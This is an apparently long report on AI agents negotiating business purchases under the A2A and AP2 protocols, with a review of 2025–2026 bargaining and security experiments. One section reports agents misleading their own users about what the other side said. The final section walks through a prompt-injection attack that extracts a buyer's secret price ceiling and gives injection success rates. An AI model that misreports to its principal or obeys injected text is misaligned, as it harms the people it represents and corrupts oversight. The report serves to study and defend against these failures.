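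A2A messages and artifacts also have no signature field. Encryption protects them in transit, but afterwards each company has only its own log, which it could have edited. Cars sign their routine speed reports under IEEE 1609.2, so those reports are better evidence of what was sent than an A2A order for $17,750.

A2A largely avoids the old objection to FIPA ACL, that nobody could verify an agent's beliefs, because it defines almost no message meanings. Companies can add them through extensions. An extension could define the fields of an offer and the message that makes it binding, and a seller could mark the extension as required in its agent's card, so that the agent rejects clients that don't support it. This would work well if many companies adopted the same extension, but if each large seller wrote its own, buyers would again need custom connections.

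### What a signed Agent Card proves

A provider may sign its Agent Card. Its software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then signs everything except the signature field with a secret key. Before checking the signature, a client puts the card into the same form and leaves out the signature field.

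A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. It ties the card to the seller only if the client knows that the key is the seller's. The signature may include an address for fetching the public key, so a forger can write a card in the seller's name, sign it with a new key, and give an address where the matching public key is available. The signature is then valid. To catch the forgery, the client must already have the seller's key or accept keys only from an address it knows the seller controls.

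A signature on a card doesn't prove that the agent has the skills it lists, that it is authorized to sell on the company's behalf, or that its descriptions are safe for a language model to read. Cards don't need an expiry date, so someone could hand out an old card with an outdated address, and it would pass the signature check until the provider withdrew the key.

Signatures are most useful when a card comes from a registry or another third party. If the client downloads the card directly from the seller's website over an encrypted connection, the site's certificate provides much of the same assurance. The specification makes signing optional but recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* recommends treating who published a card as one of three separate questions about identity.

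### Old messages, long chains and registries

In a replay attack, an attacker resends an old, genuine message. A2A 1.0 has little specific protection against this. Each message has an identifier, which the receiving agent "may" use to spot duplicates. The protocol does not require messages to have a timestamp or expiry date. AI Era's *A2A Protocol* notes that companies have to add such protection themselves.

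Encryption stops most outsiders from recording messages, so accidents may be more common. Suppose the buyer's agent orders 500 sensors in a single message at the list price of $38 each, loses its connection before the reply arrives, and resends the order. A seller's agent that doesn't compare identifiers will create two tasks and may ship 1,000 sensors for $38,000. If the buyer's agent gave the second copy a new identifier, even a seller's agent that compares them couldn't tell it from a second order. The bargained purchase is safer because its acceptance refers to a particular task, and a completed task rejects further messages.

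The protocol also offers little support for chains of agents. Suppose the thermostat maker's office assistant asks a purchasing agent for sensors, the purchasing agent asks a broker's agent, and the broker's agent asks the seller's. When the seller needs approval, each agent can set its own task to "authorisation required" and pass the request back up the chain until it reaches a person. But A2A has no standard way to pass proof of that person's authority back down. The seller authenticates the broker's agent and has to trust the broker about everyone further up the chain. If the agents pass a credential along the chain, each one could read it and perhaps use it. The specification therefore recommends encrypting such credentials and tying each one to the agent that asked for it.

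Engineers at the data company Eon moved three specialised agents of their internal assistant behind A2A. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. These gaps appeared even though no outside companies were involved. Eon's team would choose A2A again.

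A2A allows agent registries but defines no standard way to search them, as Agentic Portal's *Agent Discovery in A2A* confirms. A buyer's agent comparing suppliers in three marketplaces may need three separate connections, which makes it harder for the buyer to benefit from competition between sellers. The specification also sets no rules on what a registry must check before it lists an agent. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, surveys the ways agents can find each other and the remaining gaps, but doesn't recommend a particular method.

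### Mandates: proof of authority to pay

Payment protocols provide some of the authority and commitment that A2A lacks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised its agent to buy or pay.

The first version of AP2 had three mandates. *Agents of Commerce* describes an intent mandate, which set rules for the purchase, such as a maximum price, a cart mandate for the seller's side of the deal, and a payment mandate. Some guides, including Zinc's *What Is AP2?*, still describe these three. The current text, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy these goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Either can be open, setting limits for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular order.

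AP2 treats the buyer's agent as a possible attacker, since someone may have manipulated the language model inside it. The software that checks a mandate must therefore be ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. The screen where a person approves a mandate can't depend on a language model either.

Suppose the purchasing manager wants the agent to bargain alone until Friday, with a ceiling of $40 per sensor. The purchase would go like this:

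1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate allows exactly 500 sensors of a given model. The Payment Mandate allows at most $20,000 from the company's account. Both contain the agent's public key and expire on Friday.
2. The manager reads the limits on a trusted screen and signs both.
3. The agent bargains, over A2A or some other channel. When the two sides settle on $35.50, the seller signs a checkout for 500 sensors at a total of $17,750.
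4. The agent creates two closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the seller's checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered the order.
5. The company's credential provider, which could be its bank, checks the signatures and confirms that $17,750 is within the limit. It then releases a payment credential.
6. The agent sends this credential and the Checkout Mandates to the seller. The seller's software checks the hash and the quantity, and its payment processor takes the money.
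7. The seller and the payment processor return signed receipts.

If the manager is available at the end, the open mandates are unnecessary because the manager sees the seller's final checkout and signs the closed mandates directly.

Neither open mandate mentions $40, but together they enforce it:

| Order | Total | Exactly 500 sensors? | At most $20,000? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at $35.50 | $17,750 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
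| 500 at $39 | $19,500 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| 500 at $60 | $30,000 | Yes | No | Refused |
| 400 at $50 | $20,000 | No | Yes | Refused |

A hidden instruction in a datasheet might produce the third order. The mandates stop that order even if the instruction completely fools the agent. They do not prevent the second order, in which the agent bargains badly but stays within its authority.

If the manager had written "at most $40 each" into the Checkout Mandate, the seller would have learned the buyer's reservation price, because it has to check the limits in that mandate. The price of this order would already be final, but the seller could ask for $39.90 next time. Under AP2, agents should disclose only the limits that a verifier needs, but this doesn't keep the price limit private when the seller is the one verifying it. If the spending limit is in the Payment Mandate instead, the credential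 provider can check it and the seller doesn't need to see it.

### What the mandates don't cover

The seller's signed checkout, the buyer's mandates and the receipts give both companies evidence that neither can easily deny. This is close to the public record of commitments that Singh wanted, and much better than two private logs. The record shows what each side agreed to and paid, but not whether the sensors arrived or worked. AP2 leaves disputes for others to settle.

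A dishonest or manipulated agent might use one open mandate twice, with two sellers. Each order would be for 500 sensors and cost less than $20,000, so each would pass on its own. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first presentation was rejected, but a manipulated agent may ignore this rule. Neither seller can see the other's order. The credential provider sees both payments and could refuse the second if it tracks which open mandates the agent has used.

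Open mandates could also go out of date. If a company lowered its agent's spending limit during the talks, as in Reid and colleagues' server purchase, a mandate signed for the old limit would still pass the checks until it expired, unless the credential provider blocked it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent time to do its job. A later expiry would give the sensor buyer's agent more time to bargain, but if the buyer lowered its limit, the old mandate could stay usable for longer.

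One agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but version 0.2 does not include this, so the broker in the earlier chain would have no standard way to show that the thermostat maker's manager had approved the purchase.

### Other payment protocols

Several other protocols from 2025 and 2026 cover related parts of a purchase. The payments company Eco sorts them by function, placing Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol with AP2 under authorisation. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol handle the checkout. Coinbase's x402 transfers the money in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value usually tracks the dollar.

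Most of these can work alongside AP2. AP2 is compatible by design with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which can supply the checkout that the mandates refer to. The protocols probably compete mainly at the checkout, where a seller may have to support two of them to reach the customers of different AI companies. AP2 is still at version 0.2, and its specification defers several practical matters, including an automatic way to retrieve a Checkout Mandate in a dispute. Eco's list of functions does not include bargaining.

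### How widely companies use A2A

More than 50 companies supported A2A at launch, and more than 150 organisations do now. Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer it in their cloud services, and Rijo lists Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Atlassian among the other companies with built-in support. Developers can use official toolkits in six programming languages. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support for version 1.0 within seven weeks of that version's release. These facts show that a company could easily run an A2A agent, but they don't show that many companies do.

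The best public count suggests that few providers publish an Agent Card. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) looked for one on 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies that offer software interfaces. Of the 20,185 hosts that answered, only 65 providers had a card, or about 0.3%. Fifteen of them had it only under the old file name, which current clients don't check.

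Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards met the standard, but the test was too strict. It penalised cards for using the field "supportedInterfaces", which version 1.0 requires, and for lacking a main address, although version 1.0 moved the addresses into that field. Some of the cards that failed may therefore be correct. Others had real errors, such as giving their capabilities as a list when every client expects a set of named fields. Several of the cards that passed describe MCP servers, so some companies want the card but not the rest of A2A.

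The count misses private agents, because a company that uses A2A only internally, as Eon does, or only with selected partners has no reason to publish a card. Dougherty recommends A2A but wrote in September 2026 that its usage remained low and that the most advanced multi-agent systems still ran on a single machine. A picture caption in Rijo's article puts adoption at 5 of 22 AI firms, but the figure adds little because the caption doesn't identify the firms or define use.

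## What happens when agents bargain for different people: the experiments of 2025 and 2026

A2A leaves the bargaining to free text, so the price of the 500 sensors would depend mostly on how well each side's language model negotiates. In 2025 and 2026 several groups measured this by having models negotiate with each other thousands of times. Most of the failures they found were honest mistakes. In most cases nobody had told the agents to cheat, but they overspent, sold at a loss, or consistently got their principals a worse deal than the other side's agent got.

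### Broken budgets and loss-making deals

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over 50 real products, picked at random from a list of electronics, vehicles and property. Every model played both buyer and seller, against every other model and against itself. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent got one of five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget no acceptable deal existed, so the right move was to walk away.

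Both agents had instructions to reject any deal outside their limits, but some accepted such deals anyway. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller. For OpenAI's old GPT-3.5, the rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article about this research, describes a buyer who had $500 for an iPhone that typically costs $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900.

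A model that bargained well could still exceed its budget. OpenAI's o3 won the biggest discounts as a buyer and held its price well as a seller, but it overspent 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the wholesale costs and judged when the two agents had agreed, so a few of these apparent violations may be GPT-4o's errors.

An agent can also lose money through bad arithmetic. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes an item for $30, and a buyer resells it for $60. Their agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer's agent knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40). The buyer's expected profit is

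60 × E[min(*D*, *q*)] − *T*

where *D* is the uncertain demand, *q* is the quantity ordered, *T* is the total payment, and E means the average over possible levels of demand.

Suppose demand averages 80 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the buyer orders 80. It will sell only about 76 on average, because it has leftovers when demand is weak and can't sell more than 80 when demand is strong. At $60 each, its expected revenue is about $4,560. An agent that multiplies 80 by $60 gets $4,800, and might agree to pay $4,700, losing $140 on average. In the experiment's main block, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, 138 deals had a negative expected profit for one side. In 109 of them, the buyer's agent had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

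Nearly all the loss-making deals came from older models. The oldest and cheapest model from each vendor made them in 19.2% of negotiations, the mid-priced models in 0.6%, and the flagships never. Most came from GPT-4o-mini, which made them in 36.2% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B, which did so in 20.0%. Unlike newer "reasoning" models, neither works through a problem before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older model that does reason first, made them in 2.9%.

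When flagship models from different vendors bargained with each other, 3 of 1,440 deals lost money for one side. At that rate, a company that placed 10,000 orders a year would sign about 20 such deals annually. Liang and Xu consider automatic profit checks necessary only for the weaker models, but the checks require so few resources that there seems to be little reason to omit them for any model. An AP2 mandate already checks orders against a buyer's budget. With a budget of $5,000, it would not catch the $4,700 order, because that loss depends on a demand forecast the mandate doesn't contain.

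### Poor deals within the limits

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, when buyers' agents had budgets above the retail price, several models sometimes paid more than retail while staying within budget, although they could see the retail price. In the transcripts, the seller's agent often asked about the budget early on, the buyer's agent revealed it against its instructions, and the seller's agent then based its price on that figure. If an agent buying a sensor revealed its $40 ceiling, the seller's agent would likely offer prices close to $40.

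Generous budgets also seemed to make agents bargain less. Many accepted the first price within their budget, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of this gap arises because an agent whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Even so, buyers may be wise to give their agents a lower limit than the real one. The sensor buyer could set a limit of $36 and require a manager's approval for anything higher, but might lose a deal while the manager is away.

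Other agents, which were weak models with small budgets, kept asking for a lower price after the seller's agent had stated its minimum, until they hit the limit of 30 rounds. The monotonic concession protocol of 1994 would have ended such talks the first time both sides repeated their offers in the same round.

When several sellers compete, the bigger danger is that the buyer's agent stops too early. In late 2025 Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, talk to their agents and place orders. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If one seller quotes $38 for the sensors and a slower one quotes $34, a buyer's agent that takes the first offer overpays by $2,000. Contract Net avoided this problem in 1980 by setting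 a deadline for bids and ranking them afterwards, and a few lines of ordinary code could do the same for a language model.

With only one seller, going first hardly matters. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers got 54.1% of the gain when their agents made the opening offer and 52.8% when the seller's agent did.

### When one side has a better model

Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weak agent by comparing 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1–2% more than buyers with R1, and sellers with a weaker model received 7–14% less. Payments averaged about $1.4 million, so property deals dominate these figures.

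Zhu and colleagues say these sellers earn up to 14% less, but that figure is for revenue, and the loss of profit could be far greater. If the sensor seller's price fell by 7%, from $35.50 to about $33, its gain over its $31 floor would fall by more than half. A 14% cut would take the price below that floor.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the effect with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and spoke to a Claude model for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then traded with each other on Slack, and the employees could not intervene. Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.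 The employees met to exchange goods for only one of the all-Opus markets, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus represented its owner and $38 when Haiku did.

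The participants did not seem to notice, rating Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Anthropic also showed them the results of all four markets side by side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Tossing 28 coins would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

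People may be unable to tell when their agent has bargained badly, or the participants may have cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars, especially when Anthropic had supplied the money. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market adversarial. A purchasing department that bought sensors every month would have more reason to compare prices, but it would still need to know what a better agent would have paid.

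### When the models come from different vendors

All the agents in Project Deal came from one vendor. Liang and Xu also paired flagship models from three vendors, with 240 negotiations for each combination of buyer and seller. The table gives the buyer's average share of the gain and includes each model's results against itself.

| Seller's model | Buyer: GPT-5.2 | Buyer: Gemini-3-Pro | Buyer: Qwen3-Max |
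|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 66% | 79% | 91% |

A model's results against itself poorly predict its results against other models. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max gets 91% of the gain when the seller is a copy of itself, mostly because Qwen3-Max is a weak seller. Gemini-3-Pro splits the gain almost evenly with a copy of itself but beats both rivals on average, partly because it opens with very demanding offers and only its own copy makes similarly demanding offers in return.

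If the sensor deal divided in the same way, GPT-5.2 would pay $36.59 to a seller that used GPT-5.2 and $34.02 to one that used Qwen3-Max, a difference of about $1,280 on the order. Both models are flagships, so the gap does not simply reflect one side paying for a better model class. Within one vendor's range, price and quality better predicted the results. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average selling to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2.

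These shares describe particular models under one set of prompts, and vendors replace their models often. A company also may not know which model the other side is using, because A2A treats the other agent as opaque. Liang and Xu call the choice of vendor a decision about who gets the money. That seems right, but a company would have to repeat the test with each new model against a range of opponents.

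### How much instructions matter

Although principals can't change how a vendor trained its model, they can tell it how to bargain. In Project Deal, these instructions made surprisingly little difference. Some employees asked for a friendly agent, and others told theirs to bargain hard and start low. Anthropic found that items from the aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found that the aggressive style had no statistically significant effect on prices. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less either.

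Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel, reached a similar result. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents pitched and traded the books. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the agents' negotiating results more than the instructions did.

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, which then competed in a round-robin tournament. MIT Sloan reports that the entrants came from more than 40 countries. Liang and Xu report that the tournament had 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations, and that the wording of prompts was a central influence on the results.

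Several findings from human negotiation also held for AI agents. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, reached more deals and did better overall. Dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. Long conversations tended to end without a deal. These are correlations, so some agents may have talked longer and failed to agree because they were far apart.

Some entrants also used prompt injection against the opposing agents. The contest was meant to compare negotiating styles, but a high score could partly reflect how easily an opponent's model followed injected instructions. A seller that chose its agent based on such scores might get one that had relied on tactics the seller could not lawfully or safely use.

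Instructions may have mattered more here because the entrants worked on theirs, while Anthropic's employees mostly gave a sentence or two about tone. The effect of an instruction also depends on what it changes. Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after each extra round. At 0.9, a profit of $1,000 is worth $900 to the agent one round later, and at 0.4 it is worth $400. Both agents knew both numbers. When the buyer had 0.9 and the seller 0.4, buyers got 71% of the gain. With the numbers reversed, they got 40%.

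This had a bigger effect than the model's price tier, the level of demand or who opened the talks, although the four factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in how agents split the gain. The agents responded less than theory predicts. Fully rational buyers would have got 91% and 13%.

Since a round takes seconds, a company could make its agent patient with almost no real downside. The other company could do the same, and any advantage from patience would then largely cancel out. Talks lasted longest, at 3.4 rounds on average, when both agents had a factor of 0.9. In practice neither agent would know the other's factor, and Liang and Xu did not test how agents behave when they have to guess it.

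### What the agent knows about its principal

An agent can bargain well for the wrong thing. In Project Deal, nobody had told one employee's agent that he already owned a snowboard, and it bought him another of the same model.

Project Swap measured how well agents knew their principals' preferences. Each participant talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and separately ranked ten books. The agent then ranked the same books. It put 61% of pairs in the same order as its principal, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, while guessing would get about 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is a weak basis for spending someone's money. Anthropic found that the markets fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals, and less because they traded badly, so a more skilful negotiator would not fix the main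 problem.

Business purchases are easier in one respect, because a specification can list the sensor's model number and accuracy. But it may not mention that each day of delay would cost the factory $2,000. An agent that doesn't know this could accept delivery a week late in return for a discount of 50 cents per sensor, or $250 in total.

Keeping the principal involved helps the agent but has an odd side effect. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that received written preferences at the start with agents that could consult a user throughout and needed the user's approval for the final deal. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models and seven games, from selling a bicycle to dividing camping supplies. Another language model played the user, and both sides' agents always ran on the same model.

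Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. About half of that gain remained if the user took part only in an opening conversation, and none remained if the user only replied with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The gains were largest where two agents divided money or settled a single price, so they came at the other side's expense. In the two games where both agents could benefit by trading things they valued differently, a user made no significant difference. The other side had no user in these comparisons, so part of the advantage might disappear if both sides had one.

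The agents also became less accurate. In 14.3% of negotiations with a user, the agent misled its own user at least once, usually by misreporting what the other side had said. For instance, one agent told its user that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had not said so. The share of negotiations with misleading statements or similar conduct towards the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Longer conversations explain about a third of that increase.

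Agents with a user also presented flexible preferences as fixed limits more often, in 17% of negotiations compared with 3%. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent then told the other side that it was non-negotiable. A human negotiator might do this deliberately. Pan and colleagues found almost no link between this tactic and a better payout, and none for the misleading statements, which they regard as a failure rather than a strategy.

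This matters for any safeguard that relies on human approval. If the sensor buyer's manager has to approve a price of $38, the decision may rest on the agent's claim that the seller refused to go lower. AP2's trusted screen would show the manager the seller's signed total, which would expose a false price but not the fact that the seller had been willing to take $36. To learn that, the manager would need the transcript or a summary from software other than the agent.

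### Free text and structured offers

Agents that negotiate in free text can trade things that no form would have a field for. In Project Deal, one agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, and another agent accepted. The agents closed 186 deals without a set protocol, which is good evidence that language models can negotiate without one when the stakes are low.

The experimenters, however, often needed a second model to work out what the agents had agreed. Liang and Xu let agents write messages alongside an offer with numeric fields, then checked the final terms with models from two vendors. The two models' readings almost always matched, but in four cases GPT-4o-mini had put the price per unit in the field for the total payment. In the sensor deal, the same mistake would produce an order for 500 sensors at a total of $35.50. Checking that the total equals quantity times unit price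 would catch the mistake, but only if the offer has a separate field for each of the three.

Long free-text conversations can also make an agent lose track of whom it represents. Salesforce researchers called this "echoing" in 2025. A buyer's agent might start to talk like the seller's agent and recommend the product it was supposed to bargain over. Across three kinds of task, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and task, and rose as conversations grew longer. Reasoning models still did it in about a third of conversations. Requiring structured responses at certain points cut the rate to 9%.

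Structure does not make the split more equal, though. Liang and Xu ran 2,160 negotiations in which the agents could exchange only numbers. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51%. With either of Google's two stronger models on both sides, the split moved towards the seller. The differences between vendors persisted, so they do not come only from persuasive language. A company that switches from free text to numbers to get fairer terms might only change who benefits.

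The most sensible design probably lets the agents discuss delivery problems or substitute parts in plain English but puts the offer itself in a structured record with a field for each term. Only that record is binding, and ordinary software checks it against the principal's limits before the agent may accept.

### What better models have fixed

Better models have made some of these failures rare. Flagships in 2026 almost never agreed to a loss, and the best models now compare well with trained people. *PieArena*, a test that draws on 167 negotiations between people at a business school and over 25,000 between AI agents, reports that frontier models perform at the level of MBA students. (*PieArena* (2026) chose its models from a pool of 326.)

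The gap between the two sides, by contrast, depends on their relative skill. Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the larger ones generally got better deals in both roles. A cheap model in 2027 may bargain better than the best model of 2025, but it will face the expensive models of 2027. Vendors sell cheap and expensive models at the same time, and some people will always use the cheap one.

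Misreporting to users has become rarer in some newer models, though not all. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in half of its negotiations, the newer Claude Sonnet 5 in 16%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in fewer than 2%. It is less clear whether newer models still have the bias towards first offers, because Microsoft tested models from 2025.

Researchers are still trying to establish which model wins and why. To study this, Yale analyzed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). Yale's December 2026 announcement did not name the models or the winner.

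### Easier trade and unequal shares

Letting agents bargain can produce many worthwhile deals that otherwise would never happen. In Project Deal, an agent bought 19 ping-pong balls, a purchase few people would spend an hour haggling over, and 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service. In Liang and Xu's experiment, agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gain, not counting losses from delay. That share can exceed the 84% ceiling in the double-auction example because here both agents knew from the start that a worthwhile trade existed. Pactum's agents likewise handle small Walmart contracts that would cost too much for people to negotiate one by one.

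Whether a weak agent is worth using depends on the size of the buyer's order, because the loss grows with the price while the labour saved stays roughly the same. Overpaying by 2% costs $355 on a $17,750 order, and having a person negotiate may be cheaper. On a $500 order it costs $10, which is less than the cost of half an hour of a purchasing manager's time. In an economic analysis of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect users to make this kind of trade-off between decision quality and saved effort.

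Sellers face a greater risk, because the 7–14% that weaker sellers lost in Zhu and colleagues' experiment would exceed many suppliers' profit margins. A small supplier that deals with one large customer may also have no alternative. Even a supplier that gains from every deal could fall steadily behind competitors with better agents and, judging by the participants in Project Deal, might not realise why.

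Fixed prices would stop bargaining skill from affecting what buyers pay. If the sensor seller posts a price of $38 and refuses to haggle, every buyer faces the same price, whichever model it uses. A buyer with a strong agent then loses the chance to pay $35.50, and a buyer whose limit is $37 gets no sensors, although the seller would have made $3,000 by selling at $37.

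## Hostile messages and false identities, 2025 to 2026

In the bargaining experiments, agents mostly lost money through their own mistakes. A counterparty can also cause losses deliberately, by sending text that hijacks the other side's language model or by posing as another company. Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks in laboratories. The newest models resist the cruder attacks well, but in tests from October 2026 they still often followed injected instructions that made a small, plausible change to their task.

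### Why negotiating agents are exposed

A language model receives its principal's instructions and the counterparty's message as one sequence of text. Developers train models to prioritize the principal's instructions, but this learned behavior sometimes fails, and prompt injection exploits those failures.

An agent that summarises web pages could in principle ignore every instruction it finds there, but a negotiating agent has to act on some of its counterparty's requests. Honest counterparties routinely send messages such as "Please confirm the quantity" or "we need a delivery address before we can quote", and an agent that ignored them all could not complete a purchase. On the seller's side, A2A labels messages from the client "user", which is also the usual label for the person a chat model serves. A careless developer could therefore give the buyer's text the same authority as instructions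 from the seller's own staff.

In a ten-round negotiation, the attacker also gets several attempts and can learn from each reply. In a small test of agents connected by A2A, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a single injected prompt failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. *IterInject* (2026) used feedback from failed attacks to improve the next ones, which raised the success rate from near zero to between 33% and 90% on four models.

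### From one message to a leaked ceiling

Suppose the buyer's agent has a prompt that contains its $40 ceiling and an order to keep it secret. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, uses a prompt of this kind, so the model that reads the other side's messages also knows the secret. An attack by the sensor seller might go like this:

1. The seller's agent answers an offer of $32 with a price of $45. Its message also contains a passage that looks like a routine requirement and asks for the buyer's highest authorised price.
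2. The buyer's software checks the login, the format and the task identifier. Everything is in order, because the message really does come from the seller, and the software passes the text to the model.
3. The model now has an order to keep the ceiling secret and a plausible reason to state it. If it treats the passage as part of the purchase, it writes "$40" in its reply.
4. The software sends the reply. Since the reply doesn't commit the buyer to anything, no spending limit applies.
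5. The seller's agent comes down to $40 and refuses to go lower.
6. The buyer's agent accepts. The order costs $20,000, which its mandate allows, and the purchasing manager sees a normal purchase within budget.

Compared with a price of $35.50, the buyer has lost $2,250, its entire gain from the deal.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how often such leaks happen and how much agents lose from them. The agents negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal, against a counterparty that followed fixed rules. If an agent revealed its limit, the counterparty offered exactly that amount and did not change its offer. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret got 70% of the achievable gain on average. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this to zero.

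Liu then tested 17 open-weight language models, which anyone can download. The models followed an instruction injected into the counterparty's message in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained one. In one episode, Gemma-4-12B responded to a fake compliance check by sending its principal's passport number and home address. The share of episodes in which an agent failed its principal was 16 percentage points higher with injection than in the same situations with a cooperative counterparty. False urgency and invented rules made no significant difference.

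Many leaks occurred without injection. The 17 models revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of all episodes, and 16 of them revealed it more often than they broke it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) includes a test in which a used-car buyer simply asks for the lowest price the seller would take, a question that a filter looking only for hidden commands would miss.

The counterparty in Liu's tests exploits leaks more aggressively than today's language models usually do, so real losses may be smaller. The tests also did not include the strongest commercial models.

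### How well the newest models resist

The strongest models have become much harder to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, a dishonest seller that attacked 1,000 buyers once each could expect about five successes.

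Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Safeguards around a model can matter as much as the model itself. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that the safeguards cut the success rate of hijacking attempts against Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. A company that builds its own negotiating agent on a vendor's model may not get those safeguards automatically.

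Failure rates also depend on how an attack reaches the agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks through chat and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that an agent processes. A seller's datasheet is an example of such content.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection test, but the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A seller's agent could easily make such a claim, for instance that the buyer's manager had already approved $45.

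Most of these tests may also be too easy, because the attacker usually wants something unrelated to the agent's task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller changes. In one banking task, the user wanted to schedule a payment of 50, and the injected text called for 51. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded in two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

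| Model | AgentDojo, unrelated goal | AgentDojo, altered task | AgentDyn, unrelated goal | AgentDyn, altered task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 1.0% | 16.8% |
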